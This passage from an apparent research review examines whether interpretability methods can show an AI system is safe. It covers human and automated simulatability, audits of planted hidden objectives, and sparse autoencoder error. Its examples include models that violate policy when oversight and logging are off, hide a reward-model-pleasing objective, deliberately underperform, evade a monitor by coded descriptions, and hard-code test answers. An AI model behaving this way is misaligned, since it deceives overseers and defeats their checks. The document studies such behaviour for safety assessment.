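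People who can simulate a model also don't necessarily use it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh (2018) reported experiments in which 3,800 participants were better at simulating a model when it was small and they could see how it worked, but were no better at following its predictions when that would have helped them.

Questions about all inputs are harder still. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people short specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times. Each specification limited the plans a team could follow in a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid. Participants had to judge whether every permitted plan would win, whether some permitted plan could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy the specification.

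Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, meaning that every permitted plan won, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 percent. Participants tended to give that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that permitted a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety assessment. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly.

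A natural remedy is to make people work through examples before they answer. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried this with 55 people and a similar game. Two of the three groups had to construct three winning runs before they could answer "valid", or one losing run before they could answer "invalid". One of these groups also had software that checked whether its runs obeyed the specification. Average accuracy was 65 percent, with no significant difference between the groups. (The earlier 45 percent is not directly comparable, because participants there chose among three answers.)

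In this experiment, one losing run proves that a specification is unsafe, but three winning runs do not prove that it is safe, because all the other runs remain unexamined. The same is true of simulating a high-level model case by case. The figures from these studies do not transfer directly to safety assessment, because the participants were paid volunteers and the specifications were for games, not causal models of networks. The results are still a good reason to use a solver, rather than a person working by hand, to answer questions about all inputs.

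Much of the later research on simulatability gives people an explanation of a model instead of the model itself. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguished two tasks that researchers still use. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes them as forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, people use an explanation to predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its output and explanation, then predict what happens when the input changes.

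Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 people the counterfactual task. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without and then with GPT-4's own explanation. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the second question. Others were persuasive but irrelevant and led some people to abandon a correct prediction. The study was small, and GPT-4's account of itself is much weaker evidence than a causal model that has passed interchange interventions. But an assessor's confidence after reading a clear description is evidently a poor measure of how well they can predict the system.

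### Size against faithfulness

These limits matter because researchers often have to enlarge a high-level model to cover more of what the network does. Suppose they add inputs to the payment model for whether the date falls on a weekend and whether the reference number has the supplier's usual format. The number of input combinations rises from 4 to 16. Adding ten yes-or-no features of the note raises it to 16,384, and a person working through one combination a minute would need about 34 eight-hour days. Ten features are still a crude summary of free text.

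Structure in the model can reduce the number of cases an assessor has to check. If the ten features affect the decision only through one intermediate variable, "note looks suspicious", the assessor can check the 1,024 combinations that determine this variable and then the 32 combinations of it with the other four inputs, for a total of 1,056 cases instead of 16,384. This saving holds only if the network also keeps the note's effects separate in this way, which researchers would have to establish by intervening on the network. Adding variables can improve the model's description of the network, but as Pîslar and colleagues point out, a model with more interesting structure also has more chances to be inaccurate.

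*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats simplicity as part of an abstraction's value, but it is hard to say how much faithfulness an assessor should give up for simplicity. None of the studies above asked people to simulate a high-level model that researchers had extracted from a trained network. Slack and colleagues' figure of 100 operations is a rough guide to what an untrained person can manage for one input. A solver can handle far larger models, but then the solver does the simulating instead of the person.

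### When a machine does the simulating

Human studies are slow and expensive, and when a system writes text, people cannot feasibly list every output an explanation allows, as *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) notes. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models in place of people. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model reads a description of a task, sees examples of another model's predictions with explanations, and predicts that model's outputs on new examples. Its accuracy is the simulatability score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead trains a predictor with the same architecture as the model it predicts, and cites a positive correlation between simulatability scores of this kind and people's judgements of how useful explanations are.

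Other results give less reason to substitute these scores for human ones. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model's predictions matched the participants' only about 60 percent of the time, on questions with two possible answers. Explanations improved the accuracy of the weaker language model by about 30 percentage points and of the stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 for people. The people and the language models were given different tests, and the models could apparently decline to guess, which may account for part of the gap.

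A language model can also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a description of a classification task and the names of the classes. On several datasets, these simulators still predicted more than 70 percent of another model's outputs. The other model had got half of the examples wrong, so giving only correct answers would have scored 50 percent. The simulators must therefore have reproduced at least 40 percent of the errors without any information about that model. Poché and colleagues suggest that simulators mostly solve the task themselves and that explanations change little. In one test on occupations, a method that showed words about teeth and dentistry as evidence for the class "dentist" had the same average score as one that showed words about scholarship and professors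 as evidence against it.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. An explanation that only revealed which label stood for which class beat every real explanation method. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing more of the cases that the original model gets wrong.

A model's explanations of its own behavior can still mislead a strong simulator. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five simulators, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, to predict how language models would respond to altered inputs. The models' explanations did not improve these predictions at first. After researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weak simulators, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, so they misled the strong ones.

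These experiments concern explanations in words or concepts. An explicit high-level model doesn't need a language model to simulate it, because a short program can follow its rules exactly. An assessor who leaves the work to that program mainly loses the chance to notice something nobody thought to ask about. For example, someone working through the payment rule by hand might wonder why it includes the account number, but a solver wouldn't flag this unless it had been set up to check for it.

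How much an assessor must trust the machine depends on its job. The assessor can test a small program that follows rules, and can confirm by hand any dangerous input it finds. If a language model reads the high-level model and judges it harmless, the assessor would need evidence that the language model is competent and has no hidden objective. A language model that is a copy of the system under assessment, or comes from the same developer, may also share that system's flaws.

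### Understanding as evidence

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but that this is less certain when companies hurry decisions and AI systems write some of the documents. In the paper's worked example, nothing an AI coding agent writes counts as safety evidence unless somebody establishes it independently, and tools the agent helped build do not count as independent checks.

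Their proposal is that the person who makes the decision should write a statement claiming to understand enough to make it, with evidence that others can challenge. The evidence concerns five capabilities. Simulating the payment rule would demonstrate them only in part:

| Capability | What the decision-maker should be able to do | What simulating the payment rule shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace why the main claims follow from the evidence | Why the rule gives a certain answer, but not why anyone should think it faithful |
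| Explain | Put the argument into their own words for a challenger | That they can follow the rule, perhaps without being able to explain the wider argument |
| Predict | Say how the case would behave if something changed | What the rule does with a new invoice |
| Challenge | Find plausible defeaters and simplifications that carry too much weight | Very little, since the rule omits the note |
| Revise | Say how the case would have to change to support the decision | Nothing |

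Simulatability therefore mainly covers prediction, and only some kinds of it. Barrett and colleagues also want the decision-maker to predict what would happen to the safety case if, for example, an important piece of evidence proved unreliable. For the payment network, this might mean knowing which claims to withdraw if the alignment map turned out to work equally well on a network with random weights.

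They also ask whether each simplification is "true enough" for the decision, an idea from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. They call such simplifications felicitous falsehoods, meaning deliberately inaccurate representations that improve understanding by exposing structure that would otherwise be hard to see. A high-level model is an obvious candidate. For example, "the note does not matter" may be true enough to estimate how many invoices the network will refuse next month, but not to rule out a trigger in the note.

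Barrett and colleagues tested most of their method over 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They examined four simplifications in an existing safety case, one of which treated an AI system's ability to act covertly as equal to a human's. None of the four qualified as true enough. Three lacked sufficient evidence and became defeaters, and changes to the case had already made the fourth obsolete.

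The statement also includes a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how far they understand the item and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If it does, they must close the gap, justify relying on somebody who understands the item, or refrain from deciding. Otherwise, they can note the gap and carry on. In the trial, one entry was the AI model's internal architecture. The team member judged that the decision didn't depend on understanding it, which was reasonable because that safety case relied largely on code review and physical limits on the robots. In an argument from simulation, the residual would need its own entry, and the decision would depend on understanding it. Relying on somebody else's understanding would not help unless that person could justify the fourth premise.

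The team also designed tests for the five capabilities. In one, the decision-maker has to find errors that an expert has planted in the safety case. In another, an expert changes one part of the case and the decision-maker predicts the consequences before seeing the answer. Writing the statements made team members notice gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build. One wrote that a good argument may make people feel that they understand it before they do. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so there is no evidence that they can detect when someone only feels that they understand a case.

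## Recognising a deceptive or hidden objective in the model

Suppose a high-level model is faithful, an assessor can work through it, and nothing dangerous lies in the residual. The third premise then depends on whether the assessor would recognise any hidden objective the model contained. Some objectives would be obvious, but others would look like ordinary rules, and a misleading name could make even an obvious one seem harmless.

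### Three forms an objective can take

An objective is easiest to spot when it has its own variable. Suppose the payment model gained a variable for "the money goes to account 7731" and a rule that approves every such payment. The assessor would have to work out this variable for every invoice, so they would see it in the first case they tried. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a similar easy case inside a network, where a feature is active whenever the system deceives. They doubt that simple kinds of deception share such a feature, and expect each kind to have its own mechanism.

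A model's objective can also depend on whether anyone is watching. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of small language models with planted rules, gives the example of a model that violates a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. The rule is plainly suspicious when written out, but someone who only steps through individual cases might miss it, depending on how the decision tree is laid out. Every path through a Pando tree checks all the fields in the rule, so a reader would see the logging check in any single case. If the tree instead stopped as soon as it had an answer, a reader who started with high oversight would reach "comply" without seeing that check.

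Simulation has an advantage over behavioural testing here because assessors often can't make a test look like ordinary use. In the high-level model, they can set "looks like an audit" to "no", leave everything else alone and see whether the decision changes. A change isn't always sinister, since a company may want its system to refuse dummy invoices, but the assessor then knows exactly what to ask about.

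An objective spread over many rules is much harder to see. Suppose the payment limit starts at £1,000 and rises by £500 for each of four features of an invoice: a date in the last week of the month, an amount in whole pounds, a reference number ending in zero, and a supplier that joined in the past year. An accounts department might have a reason for any of these. But if one supplier's invoices always have all four, its limit is £3,000. An assessor who worked through a £2,800 invoice from that supplier would find four unremarkable steps and an approval, and none of the steps would name the supplier.

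Reading every rule might not reveal the favouritism either. The rules favour one supplier because they match its habits, and the model doesn't contain those habits. A solver could list every combination that permits more than £1,000, but somebody would still have to compare the list with the suppliers' habits to see who benefits.

Smith and colleagues make the same point with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to unmask an attack by another. The program may have no internal variable for discovered attacks, because its search through possible moves finds each one separately. They don't think language models work in quite this way, but the example shows that a system can behave in a consistent way without a single internal cause. Their extreme case is a lookup table that stores an answer to every question. Some of the answers may be lies, but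 nothing in the table's structure distinguishes them from the true ones, so only a reader who already knew the truth could find them.

### Names and what they stand for

So far the variables have had accurate names. Now suppose researchers model an AI adviser with a variable called "user's interest" that determines which of two pieces of advice it gives. They chose the name because, in their tests, the variable selected the advice that helped the user. But it may actually track which advice will please the user, which is usually the same advice. The assessor would then wrongly conclude that the adviser serves the user, when it gives whatever advice will please them and helps only when that advice is also good.

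Interchange interventions may not reveal that a variable's name confuses the user's interest with the user's approval. A swap tests the name only if the two differ on the source input. If they differ on 2 percent of source inputs, and the network otherwise follows the high-level model exactly, interchange intervention accuracy is still at least 98 percent with the wrong name.

The payment rule has less of this problem because "payee known" can be defined explicitly, for example as being on a certain list, which the assessor can check. "User's interest" is hard to define this way, so a person or a language model has to judge its value for each example. Monitoring a running system for features of high concern depends on the same kind of judgement.

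One precaution is to replace every name in the model with a neutral label, much as Poché and colleagues did with class names, and ask the assessor to explain again why the model is safe. If the explanation no longer works once "user's interest" becomes "V3", it depended on the name and not on the rules.

Zhong and colleagues measured how easily a tool can identify the right concept but mistake its role in a model's decision. They took 80 models that decide whether to buy a car and examined what determined the importance each tool gave to five of the input fields. For the logit lens, which translates a network's intermediate values into words, the identity of the field explained 47 percent of the variation. Whether the field played any part in the model's decision explained only another 2 percent. For relevance patching, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output,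 the figures were 3 and 56 percent. Like a probe, a tool such as the logit lens can detect information that the network doesn't use.

### Variables with no human name

Some of a model's features may have no accurate name. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. Their examples are all hypothetical. One is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch in a computer program. "Broken expectation" only roughly describes what these have in common, and the network's distinction might be more exact.

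Pierucci and colleagues' argument is partly mathematical. They treat any set of a network's possible internal states as a property that the network could have. If the number of states is infinite, there are uncountably many such sets, by Cantor's theorem, but only countably many finite descriptions, so most properties have no description. A real network has a finite number of states, N, and therefore 2^N properties, each of which can be described in principle, though the description may be far too long to use. This counting argument proves little by itself, because it applies equally to the readings on a thermometer. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the network does not use most of these properties, and that only experiments can show whether trained networks use any that people cannot interpret.

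Their point about how researchers search is more persuasive. A probe needs examples that somebody has already labelled, and researchers often judge other methods by whether the results have a readable description. So it is unsurprising that they keep finding familiar concepts such as refusal, sentiment and deception, and these findings are little evidence of how much else the model contains. A safety assessor who looks only for a variable called "deception" could miss one that has the same effect but groups situations differently.

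The best reply is that an assessor can find out what a variable does without knowing what to call it. Pierucci and colleagues describe the test themselves. Let Z be the internal variable and Y some measurable result, such as the choice of a tool or the approval of a payment. Z has a causal role if

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)),

where "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. The researcher should compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, using fresh data.

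Interventions can also help researchers choose between two names for a variable, such as "user's interest" and "user's approval". Researchers could use a source input for which the most helpful advice is unwelcome. After the swap, the model should give the helpful answer if the first name is right and the flattering answer if the second is right. This works well, but only if someone has thought of both names.

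The reply is mostly adequate for a small high-level model. If V3 has two values and neither ever leads to a payment to an unknown account, the assessor can accept V3 without understanding it. A name for V3 matters more when the assessor has to predict which value it will take on new inputs, or when the harm is hard to define, as manipulation is. Pierucci and colleagues say that even a well-established causal effect does not settle what a variable means.

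The same uncertainty applies to a variable for whether the model is being tested. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that three things are partly independent: whether a model detects a test, whether it changes its behaviour because of the test, and whether it has an internal variable for tests that researchers can steer. An assessor who found one such variable and showed that it had no effect might therefore have missed another that did.

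### Why clear examples of deception are scarce

One way to test whether people can recognise a deceptive objective is to show them systems that have one and systems that don't, but Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. To label a system deceptive in this sense, researchers have to know what it believes and wants.

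Much apparent deception could be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be planning to fool its owner, or may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. In one language-model experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. These descriptions got past the monitor, but the model may not have planned to evade it. It is also unclear whether the year-triggered models that wrote insecure code were planning to deceive anyone.

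The applicants lose their loans whether the system acts from a reflex or a plan, so an assessor should care about reflexes too. The distinction matters because a system with a plan may adapt when its developers add a safeguard, and because detecting reflexes is weak evidence that an assessor can detect plans.

Role-play also makes deception hard to recognise. In MASK, a benchmark of honesty, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it wrote the scene like fiction, describing the agent's posture and gaze. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Like an actor who says something false on stage, Gemini may not have been deceiving anyone.

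Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, but Gemini almost always dropped its MASK personas when asked to stop role-playing. A researcher who labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie might therefore be mislabelling a sincere mistake.

Smith and colleagues consider several solutions to these problems and find that each helps only partly. Researchers could look for statements the model believes are false, which are easier to produce than strategic deception, but they would still have to establish what it believes and decide how to treat fiction. They could also label answers using the reasoning that many models write out beforehand. If that reasoning contains an explicit plan to deceive, the answer is clearly deceptive, but deceptive answers without such a plan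 would be labelled honest, and a detector might learn only to recognise written admissions.

Training a model to deceive doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but not necessarily its beliefs. Researchers can try to implant a false belief with invented documents, but this sometimes fails, and success is harder to check when the model has also learned to hide the belief. Real incidents are better evidence of intent because they involve actions as well as words, but they have many more possible explanations. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector that works on simple deception might also work on strategic deception, but nobody can test this without examples of strategic deception. They still think the problem is solvable, and are most hopeful about studying agents that take actions over many steps.

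A causal model could help show whether a system's deception is a reflex or a plan. If the model contains a variable for what the auditor will believe, and changing that variable changes what the system does, that is good evidence of a plan. The absence of such a variable is weaker evidence against a plan, because Smith and colleagues count a system as having a belief if the belief helps to predict its behaviour, even when no internal variable corresponds to it.

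### Audits of planted objectives

Auditing games test whether people can detect a hidden flaw in a model, without settling what the model really intends. Researchers train a model to have a flaw and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to try to please the automated scorer that grades answers during training, which *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls reward-model sycophancy. They also trained it to conceal this. Three of the four human teams that audited the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

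This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams. It is also weak evidence for internal tools in particular, because sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal values down into features that people can try to interpret, were only one of several techniques used in the audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game in which human auditors did much worse. They had to distinguish models that deliberately underperform from harmless decoys, and they classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once they could train the models.

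Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents about it, and combined each method with two kinds of training against confession, which produced 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

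| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that the agent has begun, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools were all behavioural, and each used a second language model to write a wide range of prompts. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Internal tools raised the agent's average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. These tools made almost no difference on models that had the same training against confession but had learned their behaviour from conversations. They made the agent slightly worse on models whose training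 also penalised confessions.

Results varied more across individual cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 15 with each of two behavioural tools. No internal tool helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers.

The agents sometimes failed even after the tool had found something relevant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders correctly identified features related to the format of such problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not recognise the model's objective.

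Pando comes closer to the task of finding a small, readable rule in a model. Each of its 720 models decides yes or no from ten fields, using a planted decision tree that depends on one to four of those fields. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and tried to predict the rest. When the models gave no explanations, the auditor was right 75.0 percent of the time without tools and 79.7 percent with relevance patching. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps the connections between features, did not reliably help. When the rule used four fields, every method scored about 60 percent or less.

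Some Pando models had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and others had learned to give a false rule that used none of the real fields. The auditor's accuracy rose to 81.8 percent when it read true explanations, but with false ones it was 73.1 percent, slightly lower than with no explanation.

These audits require people both to find out what a model computes and to recognise that it is dangerous. The argument from simulation assumes that researchers have already done the first. None of these auditors received a verified high-level model, so their scores, high or low, don't show whether people would notice a hidden objective in one. A direct test would give people faithful models of several networks, only some with a planted objective, and count both false alarms and misses. AuditBench can't be used to count false alarms in this way, because all its models have a planted behaviour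 and it doesn't penalise wrong guesses.

### From planted objectives to natural ones

Success at finding planted objectives is useful only if the same techniques can find objectives that arise by themselves. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the way an objective is planted affects detection by using seven training methods to give small language models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that the quirks appeared about equally often, but the success of interpretability tools still varied greatly between training methods. The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model.

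This suggests that planted flaws are unrealistically easy to find, but *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour can also make it unrealistically hard to find, by damaging the rest of the model. Pando's original models scored 86 percent as well as the model they came from on a test of general conversation, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from that model's. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them more gently, the logit lens improved most on the models that had recovered the most general ability.

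Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which struggle with Pando's simple rules are unlikely to solve harder, real cases. That is reasonable, but some of the difficulty may have come from the damage. The detection rate on planted flaws could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on real ones, so an assessor can't correct for the difference just by lowering it.

The most direct comparison between planted and unplanted behaviour comes from *Would this change your answer?*, which collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary prompts. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when researchers renamed them "a" and "b". An AI predictor had to say whether such a change would alter the behaviour. Three tools that had helped in audits of planted flaws, including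 sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions.

The researchers' explanation is that a planted flaw tends to show up as a concept that is out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. With natural behaviour, the cause is usually something in the prompt itself, and it is hard to see that it matters. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but the descriptions from one plain-language tool stated the connection between them for only 0.6 percent of the changes that had an effect. The behaviours studied were everyday mistakes, not hidden objectives, and the predictor could not intervene on the model. Even so, the result counts in favour of causal models, because their rules state this kind of connection.

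How much a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden objective depends on how many such objectives the audit would find. As a rough example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system has a hidden objective. The assessor then runs an audit that would find 58 percent of such objectives and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.042 / 0.942, or about 4.5 percent. If the audit would find only 22 percent, the average across tools on AuditBench's hardest group of models, the chance falls to about 8 percent. Both figures assume that hidden objectives that arise naturally are as easy to find as planted ones.

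## How much of a network current methods leave unexplained

Even an assessor who could recognise every bad objective in a high-level model would still have to show that nothing in the residual could produce one. How hard this is depends partly on how large the residual is. Researchers can estimate its size in language models because their main tools split a network's internal values into a part that people can try to interpret and an explicit error term.

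### Features and errors

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called an activation. Each layer computes an update from the activation and adds it to the activation. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, which is unrelated to the residual of a high-level model. Attention layers move information between words, and MLP layers process the activation at each word separately.

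The individual numbers seldom mean much by themselves. The usual explanation is superposition: networks store more concepts than an activation has numbers, by letting the concepts overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review the evidence for this and the methods for undoing the overlap. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and writes each activation x as

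x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + e.

Each v is the direction of a feature, each f is the strength of that feature in this activation, b is a constant, and e is the error. Training keeps the error small but also limits how many features are active at once. A dictionary can hold millions of features, of which perhaps a hundred are active on any one word. A person can then read the activation as a fairly short list of features, but whatever those features don't capture ends up in the error.

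In the payment network, an autoencoder might decompose an activation into a strong "payee known" feature, a strong "amount within limit" feature and an error. If the dictionary had no feature for the trigger phrase in the note, the network's response to that phrase would probably be in the error.

An autoencoder describes the values at one point in a network but not how the network computes them. To describe the computation, researchers use a transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using a small number of active features. Replacing every MLP layer with a transcoder produces a replacement model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, which is how closely a transcoder's output matches its own layer's, from replacement, which is how closely the whole replacement model matches the original.

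Transcoders that each reconstruct their layer well can still fail when they replace the layers together, because errors accumulate. Each transcoder after the first receives an input that already contains earlier errors, and may handle it badly because it is unlike the training data. As a rough illustration, suppose a model has 17 transcoders, each with an independent 4 percent chance of spoiling the answer. All 17 would leave the answer intact only about half the time, since 0.96^17 is about 0.50. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a way to check for accumulation by testing transcoders one at a time, all together on clean inputs from the original model, and all together on inputs that include earlier errors. If the transcoders copied their layers exactly, the three tests would give similar results.

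### Why the measures disagree

The most common measure is variance explained, which is one minus the average squared length of the error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Squaring makes the error look smaller than it is. If an autoencoder explains 90 percent of the variance, the root-mean-square length of the error is √0.1, or about 32 percent, of that of the mean-centred activations. At 99 percent, it is still 10 percent. According to Shi and colleagues, autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, explained at least 65 percent of the variance, which allows an error up to 59 percent as long as the activations.

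Variance explained says nothing about whether the network uses what is missing. Loss recovered comes closer to this. Researchers replace the activation with the autoencoder's version, without the error, and see how much worse the network becomes at predicting the next word. They compare this damage with the damage from removing the activation altogether:

loss recovered = (loss with activation removed − loss with autoencoder) / (loss with activation removed − original loss).

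The share of the loss that an autoencoder recovers depends on how researchers remove the original activation for comparison. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the autoencoder raises it to 3.2. If setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 13, the autoencoder recovers 98 percent. If replacing the activation with its average raises the loss only to 5, the same autoencoder recovers 90 percent. Shi and colleagues note that published studies use both methods, so their scores aren't comparable.

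A stricter test measures how often the replacement model and the original give the same most likely next word, or how much their probabilities differ across all possible next words. This suits a safety case better because it concerns the whole network's output. But the result is still an average over the chosen text, and the test compares only outputs.

Shi and colleagues report experiments in which variance is misleading in either direction. Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary autoencoder had a cluster of 593 features around a single high-variance direction, while one trained to preserve the network's later activations and output used two. Replacing the values along that direction barely changed the output, except at the first word of a text, so most of the 593 features improved the variance score while explaining almost nothing about behaviour.

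More worrying for an assessor, an analysis could explain nine tenths of the variance in a model's internal representations and miss most of what determines an answer. Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representations of concepts into a small component, chosen for its effect on the words the model was likely to produce, and the rest. The small component accounted for a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When they exchanged it for the corresponding component of a different concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Exchanging the rest, which held more than 90 percent of the variance, had this effect in only 5 percent. The experiment used one company's private models, and the larger component was not an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

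### The error has structure

A large residual would matter less if autoencoder errors were random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on two of Google's Gemma 2 models and on Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 247,000 activations, trained a linear formula to predict each error from its activation, and tested it on activations they had held back.

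The formula predicted 15 to 72 percent of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's size. Large autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same words as small ones. The autoencoders were therefore missing something systematic. This can't be fully explained by autoencoders making every activation slightly too short, as some are known to do, because the predicted errors pointed in a substantially different direction from the activations.

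Engels and colleagues then compared the predictable part of the error with the rest, which they call nonlinear error. They trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the other, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features that a better dictionary might still learn. But it also affects the network's predictions, since restoring either part of the error repaired them roughly in proportion to that part's size.

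Researchers also disagree about whether the errors do more damage than their size suggests. Gurnee found that they raised a network's loss more than random changes of the same length did. Later studies by Heimersheim and others instead compared the errors with changes that moved the activation towards another real activation, and found no such difference. The errors thus seem to affect the network much as a partial change of input would, which gives little reassurance if that change is the addition of a trigger phrase to an invoice.

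### Circuits that need their errors

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a network's performance depends on the errors. The study used Pythia-70M, a small language model, and sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers treated every feature and every error as a node in the computation, estimated each node's effect on the choice of verb, and kept the nodes with the largest effects. They then replaced all other nodes with their average values and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. The score is 0 when every node has its average value and 1 for the intact model. The researchers call this score faithfulness, but it measures retained performance, and retaining performance is a much weaker condition than faithful abstraction.

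Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half, so features are a more compact description than neurons. But these nodes included errors, and removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, even though errors made up only 1 to 15 percent of the variance in its activations. Removing the errors in attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

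Removing only a few features also destroyed the model's performance on the task, even when the researchers left every error in place. Performance therefore depended on the errors they couldn't interpret as well as on the interpretable features.

The researchers had to make a circuit smaller to read it by hand. The one they interpreted for sentences like the example had 86 nodes. It showed the model detecting whether the subject is singular or plural and carrying this information past the intervening clause. That account is sensible and an assessor could follow it easily, but the circuit behind it scored 0.21, meaning it retained only about a fifth of the performance.

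### An exact match by construction

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied replacement models to larger networks. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read the activation at one layer and help predict the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. They trained up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

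The largest replacement model for the 18-layer network predicted the same next word as the original on about 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident, so agreement on ordinary text would presumably be higher. But the replacement model kept the original's attention layers, so it leaves attention unexplained even where the two models agree.

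Because of this gap, the researchers built a separate local replacement model for each prompt they studied:

1. They run the original network on the prompt and record the output y of each MLP layer, along with the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others.
2. They calculate the transcoder's prediction ŷ for each output and subtract it, which gives the error e = y − ŷ.
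3. They add each error back as a fixed error node and freeze the attention patterns at their recorded values, along with some scaling factors.

The local replacement model then gives exactly the original model's output, because ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y. This would be true of any transcoder, even one that always predicted zero, in which case the error nodes would carry everything the MLP layers did. An exact match on a prompt is therefore no evidence that the features explain the answer.

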